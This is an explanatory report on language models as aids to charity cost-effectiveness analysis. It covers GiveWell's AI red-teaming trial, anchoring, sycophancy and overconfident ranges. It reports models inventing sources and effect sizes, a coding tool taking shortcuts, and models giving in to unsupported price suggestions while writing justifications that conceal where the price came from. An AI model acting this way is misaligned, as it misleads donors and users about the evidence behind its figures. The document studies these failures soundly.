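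The scores probably understate how many of the claims were true. The judge marked down claims that the page did not mention or that it was uncertain about, as well as claims the page contradicted. A citation at the end of a passage counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, though the model may not have intended it to cover them all. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50–100 of its decisions by hand, but it was still a language model and made errors. In a cost-effectiveness estimate, an unsupported figure is a problem even when it is close, because the reader cannot tell which population, year or outcome it describes.

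### What GiveWell asked the models to do

GiveWell's staff sometimes "red team" their own research, meaning they look for ways it could be wrong. They did not have time to do this for every programme, so from May to September 2025 they tested whether language models could help. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the trial.

First, ChatGPT 5 Pro searched the academic literature on a programme and wrote a 15-to-20-page summary. Staff then gave a model this summary, GiveWell's published report and some internal documents, such as records of grant decisions and calls with experts. They told it to draft 20 to 30 criticisms, discard those the report already covered, estimate how much each remaining one would change the programme's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. Finally, the researchers responsible for the programme read the criticisms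 and picked out those worth investigating.

GiveWell's longer instructions were already an improvement on a simpler version, in which staff only supplied a report and asked for criticism. With the simpler version, the models often repeated points from the report, raised academic objections that didn't affect the result, or exaggerated speculative problems. GiveWell developed the longer instructions by trial and error and doesn't know which parts of them help.

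Staff tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT's criticisms the most consistently useful. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time, of which 15 went on collecting documents and running the prompts and about an hour on reading the output. They covered six programme areas:

| Programme area | Criticisms worth investigating | Of these, new to staff | Example |
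|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | 4 | 1 | Floods make water cloudy, which weakens chlorine |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | 2 | 1 | Some children would have gained weight anyway |
| Syphilis screening and treatment in pregnancy | 3 | 2 | Tests give more false alarms where syphilis is rare |
| Malaria vaccines | 2 | 1 | Local parasites may differ from the vaccine's target |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | 3 | 0 | Children may miss the doses that they take at home |
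| Bed nets | 3 | 1 | Better housing may explain part of the fall in malaria |

GiveWell judged that about 85% of the criticisms were either unlikely to affect its conclusions or mistaken about its work. Some criticized data that GiveWell does not use. The models produced at least 100 criticisms, so the six that were both worth investigating and new to staff were at most about 6% of the total. The other 11 worth investigating have some value as a test because GiveWell had already thought of them but had left them out of the documents it supplied and, according to a later comment by its staff, out of its public writing. The models had therefore not simply repeated them.

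By December 2025, staff thought the useful share had risen to around 30%, mainly because newer models invented less and understood GiveWell's work better. GiveWell calls this a rough guess because nobody had repeated the trial with the same prompts and documents.

### Invented focus groups and a baseless "15–25%"

One of the model's criticisms was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. It cited focus groups held in Kenya and Malawi in 2024, but could not substantiate them when staff asked for more detail, and a quick literature search found no trace of them. In the syphilis review, a model cited World Health Organization alerts about the supply of a penicillin drug, and staff could not find those either.

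GiveWell kept both concerns on its list. If chlorine dispensers delayed piped water by even two years, people could lose a great deal, and GiveWell plans to ask local officials about it. But without the focus groups, the criticism only raises a question and is no reason to change any number in the estimate. A reader who believed the focus groups were real might have lowered the estimate because of them.

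The models also estimated the effects of the problems they raised with no solid basis, saying for example that one "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%". A sound estimate comes from changing an input to the cost-effectiveness calculation and working out the new result. In the earlier bed net example, the nets reduce malaria deaths by 20% and averting a death costs $5,000. If better housing accounted for a quarter of that reduction, the nets' own effect would be 15%, the cost per death averted would rise to about $6,670, and cost-effectiveness would fall by 25%. A reader can check this calculation and dispute the assumption about housing, but can do neither if given only the 25% figure.

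GiveWell suspects that the models guessed because they could not work with its spreadsheets. The most complex spreadsheets have more than 1,500 lines and ten or more tabs, according to Brendan Phillips, who works on the project at GiveWell. He tried several times to convert them into databases with the coding tool Claude Code, but it took shortcuts or reached the limit on how much text it could process at once. GiveWell plans to keep its spreadsheets because outsiders can read them easily.

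### The criticisms that were right

A language model detected that GiveWell's estimate of a malnutrition programme's effect included weight gain from regression to the mean, in which an extreme measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Malnutrition programmes weigh children when they enter treatment, usually at their worst, and again when they leave. A child's weight varies with hydration, time of day and measurement error, so a child who enters on an unusually low reading will tend to weigh more at the next one even without treatment.

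GiveWell agreed that its figure was probably too high and is looking for other ways to estimate the effect. But its calculation leaves out some benefits, including antibiotics and referrals to other care, so the correct total could be closer to the original than this error alone implies.

For syphilis, the literature summary included studies that GiveWell's staff had not found. The main concern was that untreated men reinfect their partners after the women are treated. In one study from Kampala, only 18.3% of the partners of pregnant women with syphilis received treatment. GiveWell had assumed in 2022 that 32% of treated women would catch syphilis again before their next birth, and now thinks this may be too low. The summary was still far from complete, and staff later found studies it had missed.

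The criticism about housing and bed nets led to a wider check. If houses have improved since the net trials, some of the fall in malaria that researchers credit to nets may come from better walls and windows. GiveWell found the idea plausible but complicated, because nets might prevent more bites in a poor house, for example by cutting 12 a night to 3, or give fuller protection in a good one by cutting 3 to none. Staff noticed that 18 of the 23 studies in the review they rely on dated from before 2000, and that mosquito species and bedtimes have changed as well as houses. They plan to check whether their general adjustment for such differences is large enough.

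### Why thinly researched areas gained most

The models were mainly useful for comparing GiveWell's reports with published research, so they found the most where the reports hadn't covered existing studies. GiveWell had read only part of the large literature on syphilis. Its staff knew the literature on bed nets well, so the models rarely found anything new to them. Malaria vaccines are recent, so there was less research to find. Phillips judged the process worthwhile for syphilis and family planning, but not for nets or vaccinations.

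A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the same staff time would have been better spent reading the literature directly. GiveWell had not rigorously compared the two. Based on the counts in the table, 75 minutes of staff time produced about three leads on average, and following them up took additional time.

Most donors know less about any given programme than GiveWell does, so a model could tell them more new things, but they are also less able to recognise its bad criticisms. GiveWell's researchers could reject an objection to data they had never used, whereas a donor might read all 15 criticisms and conclude that the programme was in trouble.

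### Was the workflow at fault?

Todd, in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, argued that the models were good enough and that GiveWell had used them badly. Todd, an outside developer, thought that a single model with a long prompt and a pile of documents would inevitably lose track of details. He built a system that divides the work among several agents, which are copies of a model with separate instructions:

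- One agent splits the programme into topics.
- Investigators each take one topic, with a short brief on the data and adjustments that GiveWell already uses.
- A verifier checks every factual claim and citation.
- Another agent runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much the result would change.
- Two agents argue over each criticism, and a last one writes up those that survive.

A first run on water chlorination cost about $30. Of its 31 criticisms, 28 survived, and Todd reported no invented citations. He compared this share of about 90% with GiveWell's 15–30%.

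The two percentages measure different things. GiveWell's is the share that its researchers found useful, while Todd's is the share that his own agents accepted, and he acknowledged that their filters might be too lenient. Todd also used Claude, whereas GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT, and another commenter asked how he could know that the model made no difference. Todd replied that any decent model would have produced the same result, but he had not run the same model in both workflows to check. GiveWell's impression that newer models had doubled the useful share suggests that the model matters too.

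His changes address faults that GiveWell found. Recalculating the spreadsheet bases the effect size on an actual calculation, and a separate citation check should catch invented focus groups.

Phillips replied that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, in which most agents criticise the work from different points of view and others check quality. He said it performed better than the process in the original trial, but he gave no figures and did not compare it with Todd's system.

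GiveWell's latest account, in a podcast recorded on 21 August 2026, is more cautious. GiveWell said that a model it had developed could, under human oversight, catch errors in cost-effectiveness calculations that staff used to find by tedious review, but that it had had "more limited success" using AI to criticise its research. Checking a formula may be easier because the spreadsheet contains most of what the model needs, while good criticism depends on outside evidence.

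Coefficient Giving also uses models for first drafts. A staff member built a web application that turns a grant idea into a rough cost-effectiveness calculation. In *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work*, Webster (2026) says that a grant investigator still has to review the output. He says that models still invent facts, though less than they used to, but he gives no error rates.

### Allocating 1,000 lead-test kits

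GiveWell supplied its models with most of the evidence. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) tested what happens when a model has to find the data itself. Lead damages children's developing brains, and health agencies have to decide where to test first. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to distribute 1,000 blood-test kits among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, then to do the same for New York and Washington, D.C.

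The prompt listed four factors: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high results per 1,000 tests, and the share of residents with public health insurance. It described public insurance as a strong sign of vulnerability. The models had to search for the figures, rank the neighbourhoods and recommend how many kits each should get.

The researchers ranked the neighbourhoods by a "Priority Score" that combined the rate of high lead levels, the share of untested children and the share of residents with public insurance. They then counted how many of the three highest-priority areas in each of the three cities appeared in a model's top three, for a maximum of nine.

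| Model and mode | Correct areas out of 9 | Published score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, deep research | 6 | 0.66 | 19.6 minutes |
| ChatGPT 5, agent mode | 5 | 0.55 | 23.0 minutes |
| Claude 4.5, extended thinking | 5 | 0.55 | 2.6 minutes |
| Claude 4.5, deep research | 3 | 0.33 | 11.8 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, deep research | 2 | 0.22 | 3.1 minutes |

The average score was 0.46. More time did not reliably help, and Claude did worse in its research mode than when it reasoned for longer. The clearest mistake was in Washington, where ZIP code 20011 had a rate of high lead levels almost twice that of any other. Claude's research mode and Gemini left it out of their top three. None of the five put West Englewood in its top three for Chicago, although it had the second-highest Priority Score in the city.

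Afane and colleagues give two main reasons for the errors. The models often cited old figures when the same sources had newer ones (the outdated-figure fault in the earlier table). They also relied on articles that described a neighbourhood as vulnerable but contained no data on lead. For example, several models allocated many kits to Hunts Point and Mott Haven in New York, where measured lead levels were low. Afane and colleagues don't report how often each problem occurred.

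Part of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since the Priority Score gives half its weight to the rate of high lead levels and the prompt did not tell the models to do the same. Claude's research mode and Gemini both gave the most kits in Washington to areas 20032 and 20019, where more than 40% of residents have public insurance but lead levels are below the city average. That fits the prompt's emphasis on insurance. Leaving out 20011 is still hard to defend, because two of the four criteria concerned lead levels and the area also had many untested children.

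The score is also coarse because it ignores everything below third place and the number of kits each area receives. Four of the five lists for Chicago did include Englewood, the area with the highest Priority Score. The models date from late 2025, so the scores do not describe current models. An agency can avoid the search problem by giving the model its own table of test results and stating how much each criterion should count.

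### Tracing a figure to its source

A figure in a model's report may have passed through several summaries before reaching the reader. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems in which some agents search, others take notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. They checked sentences from each agent against the material that agent had received, looking for unsupported claims and missing or incomplete citations.

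Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences. One agent in Nvidia's AI-Q system, which summarised all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the agents that wrote research notes did so in 47–71%. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims its material didn't support, and the rest were citation errors. Replacing the notes with raw excerpts and telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of claims with adequate citations by about 5 percentage points.

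The checks relied on a language model whose verdicts matched human reviewers' 76% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. The difference in rates between one document and many is still large enough to be useful. A donor who wants to know what a trial found will probably get a more reliable answer by giving the model only the document reporting that trial, asking it for the sentence that contains the figure, and searching the document for that sentence.

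Suppose a model states that bed nets save a life for $5,875. GiveWell's simplified calculation for Nigeria gives roughly that cost, so the source is real. But the figure covers deaths of children under five, excludes further adjustments, and concerns a grant from December 2024. It would be a poor estimate for a country with half Nigeria's death rate.

A donor who reads only GiveWell's page might also mistake the $5,875 figure for a measurement, although the death rate used to calculate it comes from models. If a charity's website, a newspaper and a blog all repeat the figure, they add no evidence, because all three rely on the same calculation.

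Asking the model where a figure came from is a quick first test, and it exposed the imaginary focus groups. GiveWell's staff got better results when they asked for sources after finding a criticism credible. Demanding many citations at the start made the criticisms worse. A confident second answer would not have proved that the focus groups existed, because a model can also invent the details of a source, so staff had to search the literature themselves. If such a search finds nothing, the figure can stay in the calculation only as a guess, with a suitably wide range.

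## Anchoring: how numbers in the question shift the answer

The question itself can also introduce a number into the calculation, as when the donor remarks that it costs $500 to save a life. Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward such a number, whether or not the number is informative.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the classic experiment in 1974, and Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, later adapted it for language models. People saw a wheel land on 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The anchoring index expresses the effect as a fraction of the gap between the anchors:

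anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. If anchors of $1,000 and $9,000 per death averted lead to estimates of $3,500 and $5,500, the index is 2,000 ÷ 8,000, or 0.25. An index of 0 means that the anchors had no effect, and 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. Costs per death averted can differ by orders of magnitude, so it often makes sense to take the logarithms of all four numbers before calculating the index. In the second example, this gives an index of 0.21.

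### When a number should move the estimate

An anchoring index above zero is a mistake only if the number in the question carries no information about the answer. For example, a published cost per life saved is evidence about the charity it describes but a poor guide to an unrelated one.

Bayes' rule shows how far each figure should move the estimate. Suppose a model's own estimate is uncertain by a factor of 4, and a published figure for the same programme by a factor of 2. On a logarithmic scale the figure's uncertainty is half as large, so the figure should get four times the weight of the model's estimate, which makes the index 0.8. A figure for a different kind of programme might be off by a factor of 16 as a guide to this one. It should get a quarter of the weight of the model's estimate, which makes the index 0.2. A number from a wheel carries no information about the programme, so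 the index should be 0.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found both extremes in OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B. The model's median anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions but between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented commodities, where it practically repeated the anchor. The usual figure for people is about 0.49. Telling the model that it was taking part in a study of anchoring made little difference.

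Repeating the anchor is not obviously a bias in this case because, as Bose points out, the model had no other information about the commodity, which does not exist. The experiment did not include questions that the model could partly answer. Many inputs to a charity estimate are like this, such as the malaria death rate in one Nigerian state.

Jhang (November 2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models 50 factual questions and gave them a number that was 1.5 times too high or too low. Half of the anchored prompts attributed the number to a random-number generator and half to a "reliable reference source". The models did not respond uniformly to the two descriptions. This result is hard to interpret because a model that knows the right answer has good reason to ignore a wrong number from any source.

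The same study has clearer evidence from questions about everyday decisions, where the models judged which of two options was better for someone. Marking one option as a randomly chosen default had little effect on the judgments of several models, while advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances had a large effect in all of them. Those models could therefore at least partly tell an arbitrary cue from an informative one.

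### From small open models to the frontier

Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, on questions such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. The study calculated the probability each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than collecting written answers, so it could detect a shift even when the most likely answer stayed the same. Changing the wheel's number from 10 to 65 raised the expected answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points, an index of 0.13.

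The models varied widely, and Llama-2-7B's answers sometimes moved away from the anchor. The human figure comes from a single question, so the result does not prove that models anchor less than people.

Anchoring was weaker in some larger models of the time. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, a pricing test from 2025, reports an anchoring index of 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5. The other models in that test gave the same answer whatever the anchor.

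The late-2026 models Jhang tested were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Random numbers produced small average indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95. Its estimates after the high anchor were about 2.15 times those after the low anchor, when the high anchor itself was 2.25 times the low one.

A trial run showed that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew too many of the answers for a fair test, so Jhang dropped the planned statistical tests of anchoring for both. Despite the good results for these frontier models, it is therefore still unknown how strongly they anchor on quantities they are unsure of. None of the experiments covered the most capable models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the end of 2026.

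Anchors can also affect a model that is reviewing work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that models gave lower scores in seven of eight cases when they were shown earlier scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the largest absolute shift, and GPT-4.1 had one of the largest relative to the spread of its scores. Part of the effect came from presenting the task as a revision, so the earlier scores may explain only some of it. A donor who includes an old cost-effectiveness estimate when asking for a new one may likewise get an answer that is pulled towards the old figure.

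### Confidence and the pathways inside the network

A model that resists an anchor is not necessarily right. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) cite earlier work by two of them, which found that susceptibility depends on confidence. Models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. The model that confused concrete with cement in the earlier example might well have given the same figure whatever number the user mentioned.

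In their own experiment, they looked for the parts of the network responsible for the effect. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine possible answers, including the right one and both anchors. They preceded each question with a sentence about a slot machine that displayed a number. In a control version, they replaced the number with a string of Xs.

One study tested two families of openly available models. In Qwen2.5-7B with extra training to follow instructions, a low number moved the expected answer down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. Together these shifts give an anchoring index of about 0.34. The equivalent Llama model had an index of about 0.09. Without the extra training, the index was lower in both families, at about 0.25 for Qwen and 0.08 for Llama.

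To locate the effect, the researchers ran a model on the control question and then replaced most of its internal activity with activity from the anchored question, leaving a small set of connections unchanged. If those connections carry the effect, the model's preference for the right answer over the anchor should return to its level without the anchor.

Sets of connections gave much better recovery than sets of whole components. On a scale where 1 is the best possible recovery, the most reliable method scored 0.92 to 0.97 with connections, while its counterpart for components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Within each model, high and low anchors acted through largely the same pathways. These were in the middle and later layers of Qwen and the earlier layers of Llama, and the extra training changed which connections mattered most. A developer is therefore unlikely to find one faulty component to remove,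 and a repair that works for one version of a model may not work for the next.

### When the asker already has a view

Donors often reveal an opinion along with a number, for example by naming a favourite charity or saying they hope a programme costs less than $3,000 per death averted. A model may then agree with them even when the evidence doesn't support their view, a tendency called sycophancy. The most detailed recent measurements of how sycophancy affects numerical recommendations come from business pricing.

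Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini a description of an organic cotton T-shirt, its costs and its competitors, and asked them to price it. Their median recommendations were $65 and $58, respectively. The researchers then added a sentence saying that someone, from an intern to the consulting firm McKinsey, had suggested a particular price.

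Plausible suggestions had the largest effect relative to their size. The index, calculated from the reported averages, was 0.45 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-5.4 Mini when the suggested prices were about 20% below and above the model's own. It fell to 0.14 and 0.41 for suggestions about 55% away, and to 0.04 and 0.12 for prices of $10 and $160. If the same pattern holds for charities, a donor who says that saving a life costs $3,500 may distort an estimate more than one who says it costs $50.

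The source of the suggested price also affected the answer. When the suggested price was $52, Claude lowered its recommendation by an average of $2.66 if the suggestion came from an intern and $7.92 if it came from McKinsey. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a consulting firm may have evidence that the description leaves out.

The models' behaviour after they answered is harder to defend. The researchers asked "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and stated the suggested price and its source. If the model did not adopt the price, they repeated the suggestion more forcefully, up to five times in all. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model adopted exactly the suggested price.

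| Suggested price | Claude Haiku 4.5, after one challenge | Claude Haiku 4.5, after up to five | GPT-5.4 Mini, after one challenge | GPT-5.4 Mini, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10, below the cost of making the shirt | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| About 55% below the model's own | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| About 20% below | 99.6% | 100% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| About 20% above | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
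| About 55% above | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160, too high for the product | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The challenges contained no new evidence about the shirt. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48. The researchers replied that an intern had suggested $160, and Claude changed its answer to $160. It also wrote a new justification, which moved the shirt from "premium basics" to luxury. Someone who read only the final answer could not have known that the price came from the intern.

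Both are small, inexpensive models, and larger models from the same companies may shift their answers less. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash, which hardly responded to suggestions, but excluded it from the main analysis because its answers were unreliable. In a version where a suggestion came before the first answer, making the product description vaguer or leaving out some of the financial information barely changed the results.

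A cost-effectiveness estimate has several uncertain inputs, so a model has more room to agree with the user than it does when estimating a T-shirt price. In the earlier bed net example, a model can lower the cost of averting a death from $5,000 to about $3,000 by making each of the three inputs 19% more favourable: a cost of $4.22 per child instead of $5, a death rate of 5.9 per 1,000 instead of 5, and a reduction in deaths of 23.7% instead of 20%. GiveWell's ranges for these inputs in Nigeria all allow a change of that size. Each input would look defensible, even though the model chose all three to reach the donor's preferred answer.

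Longer reasoning does not rule this out. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocon (2026) report in *Sycophantic Anchors* that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, often agree with users' incorrect suggestions. They generated more than 200,000 alternative continuations of such reasoning to find the sentences that commit a model to agreeing. Simple classifiers detected those sentences from the models' internal activity with 74–85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The four models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind the main chat services.

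### Which remedies have worked

Telling a model to ignore the number does not reliably prevent anchoring. Jhang cites an experiment in which anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models of the time despite such instructions and requests to reason step by step. In simulated price negotiations, however, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found less anchoring in models with built-in reasoning (*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*).

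Jhang's main experiment tested another remedy, which was to ask for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight, and use their weighted average. The hope is that having to give several numbers will make a model consider more possibilities. The index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B, but rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120b, which had almost no anchoring to begin with.

Asking for several estimates had other drawbacks. It reduced the independent adviser's influence on gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so it may weaken a model's response to good evidence as well as to arbitrary numbers. It also made some calculations less accurate. In a later test, four other models used figures given in the question to update a probability based on new evidence. Their average error was 5.1 percentage points when they answered directly, 7.8 when they gave several estimates and 10.5 when they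 also gave weights. Asking them to work through the arithmetic first reduced the average error to 0.8 points.

Keeping the number from the model avoids anchoring. Jhang cites Christian and Mazor (2026), whose work on "self-blinding" distinguishes telling a model to ignore information from preventing it from seeing that information. They report that self-blinding reduces both bias and sycophancy.

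A donor can similarly ask for an estimate without mentioning a favourite charity, a hoped-for result or a figure from elsewhere. Mentioning the figure later in the same conversation is risky, given how often Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its first answer. It is safer to keep the first estimate and combine it with the outside figure by hand, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two. With the factors of 4 and 2 from the earlier example, an independent estimate of $5,000 and a published figure of $3,000 for the same programme combine to about $3,300.

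## Ranges that are too narrow, and how to correct them

Weighting two figures by their uncertainty works only if the stated uncertainty is right. If a model's range is half as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale, its estimate gets four times the weight it should. In the last example, the model's $5,000 estimate would count as much as the published $3,000, and the combined estimate would be about $3,900 instead of $3,300. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that language models give ranges that are too narrow, but the size of the error differs between tests.

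### Charging for width and for misses

Because coverage ignores width, researchers also use the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For a 90% interval from *L* to *U*, on a logarithmic scale,

interval score = (log *U* − log *L*) + 20 × (distance from the true value to the nearer limit, if the interval misses)

Lower scores are better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the share of misses the interval allows, so it is 20 for a 90% interval, 40 for a 95% interval and 200 for a 99% interval. The table shows scores, calculated with base-10 logarithms, for three possible ranges for the cost per death averted.

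| 90% interval | Score if the true cost is $5,000 | Score if it is $12,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 to $6,250 | 0.19 | 6.21 |
| $1,500 to $16,600 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| $50 to $500,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With this multiplier, the best strategy is to report an honest range. Raising the upper limit slightly always adds that amount to the width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 times as much if the true value lies above the limit. This is worthwhile as long as the chance that the true value lies above the limit is more than 1 in 20. The best upper limit therefore leaves a 5% chance above it and the best lower limit leaves a 5% chance below it, which together make a 90% interval.

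### Three tests with very different results

In 2025, Epstein and colleagues tested small, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on FermiEval, their set of science competition questions. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, from April 2026, covers eleven models and 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. In the third test, *QuantSightBench*, also from April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko asked eleven models to forecast the answers to 1,000 questions based on news reports, such as how large the silver market's supply deficit would be in 2025. The models could search about 320,000 news articles before answering.

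| Test | Interval requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| FermiEval | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Bayesian elicitation | 95% | 9–44%, depending on the model and its settings |
| QuantSightBench | 90% | 61.5% (DeepSeek v3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

In FermiEval, requesting a higher confidence level made almost no difference to how often intervals contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time when the requested level was 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

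Differences between the models don't explain the gap between the two tests from April 2026, because some models took both. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's 95% intervals covered 42.6% of the population statistics, while its 90% intervals covered 65–73% of the news outcomes, even with only a short background note and no search.

The news questions were probably easier. Many quantities in the news stay close to their last reported value, and a few of the answers were already public. One question was how much climate finance developed countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035. They had settled on $300 billion in November 2024, so a model could recall the answer or look it up. But the population statistics came from raw survey data, and the researchers chose figures that do not appear in published sources. FermiEval was also lenient, because the limits had to be whole powers of ten, so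 any range with two different limits spanned at least a factor of ten.

As questions get harder, a model's confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) showed this with eleven models from 2024 and 2025. They told each model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables gave the true probability. On average, the models put the chance of being within one year at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%. On easier questions, the models tended to be underconfident.

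Most inputs to a charity estimate resemble the population statistics more than the news questions. A figure as specialised as the malaria death rate in one Nigerian state may not appear in a model's training data, so the lower coverage figures are probably the better guide.

### Did "confidence interval" suggest sampling error only?

The April 2026 elicitation study may have produced such low coverage partly because of its wording. The researchers wanted credible intervals, which reflect everything a model is unsure about, but the example prompt in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* uses the phrase "a 95% confidence interval". In survey reports, a confidence interval usually reflects only sampling error, which arises because a survey questions only some people. A model that imitated those reports would leave out a larger source of doubt, whether it knows the survey's result at all.

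By a rough calculation, this could be enough to explain the result. If 100 people in a sample of 500 have some trait, the 95% confidence interval for sampling error runs from 16.5% to 23.5%, or 3.5 points either side of 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, which would be 4.6 points here. An interval of only 3.5 points either side would therefore contain the true value less than half the time, and the observed coverage was 42.6%.

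However, the other tests suggest that wording is only part of the problem. FermiEval also used the term "confidence interval", but it asked questions that no survey answers, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, so the models had no sampling error to imitate. OpenEstimate, the earlier test built on survey and company data, asked for a full probability distribution and still found overconfidence about health and finance. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a "prediction interval", and no model reached 90%. Finding out how much the wording matters would require asking the same models the same questions in both wordings.

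Stating the confidence level in the prompt helps. When Qin and Andriushchenko left it out, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%.

### Results from the second half of 2026

Newer models still give ranges that are too narrow. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on invented datasets for which the researchers knew the true effect of a treatment. The models could write and run programs to analyse the data. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time on both a realistic exam and a harder one, and giving intervals was every model's weakest skill. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centred on the truth but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra made the best yes-or-no judgments on the harder exam, such as whether the data could answer the question,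 but came fourth overall because of its intervals.

These models had data from which to calculate a margin of error, but a model that guesses a death rate from memory has to estimate how far off its guess might be, which is probably harder.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds. One was a strategy game that the researchers replayed 1,000 times from the same point, so they knew the full spread of outcomes. The models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of those outcomes, and the upper limits in particular were too low. The models' upper estimates were also too low on real measles data from US states between 1928 and 1962, where case counts 20 weeks ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time instead of the expected 25%. The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the models might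 have done better with more reasoning.

A range can also fail because it is in the wrong place. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast how changes to machine-learning systems would affect their performance. Its 80% intervals covered 51.4% of the results. When the researchers added a structured explanation of why each change should work, the intervals became 21% wider, but coverage fell to 49.3%. So a donor can't assume that a model is better calibrated because it gives a wider range.

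### More reasoning and more searching

Many chat services let the user choose how long a model reasons before it answers. Qin and Andriushchenko found that more reasoning generally improved coverage when the models had a background note for each question:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
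| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

In the elicitation study, more reasoning led to wider intervals but no significant change in coverage. Opus's median error stayed at about 23%. GPT-5.2's error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then only to 37% at high. Refusals and failures complicate the comparison. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model ran out of its allowance before giving an answer on 88.8% of the questions, and the ones it did answer were probably easier.

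The two studies may differ because reasoning helps when a model has relevant information, such as an earlier value or a trend in a background note. If a model doesn't know how common a condition is in some group, thinking for longer does not supply the missing fact. The gain from reasoning may also level off early. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Brier scores average the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

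The findings on search also conflict. In QuantSightBench, access to news articles helped the weaker, openly available models most, while the leading models gained little. In the elicitation study, web search made estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's median error roughly halved, but that improvement could have been due to chance.

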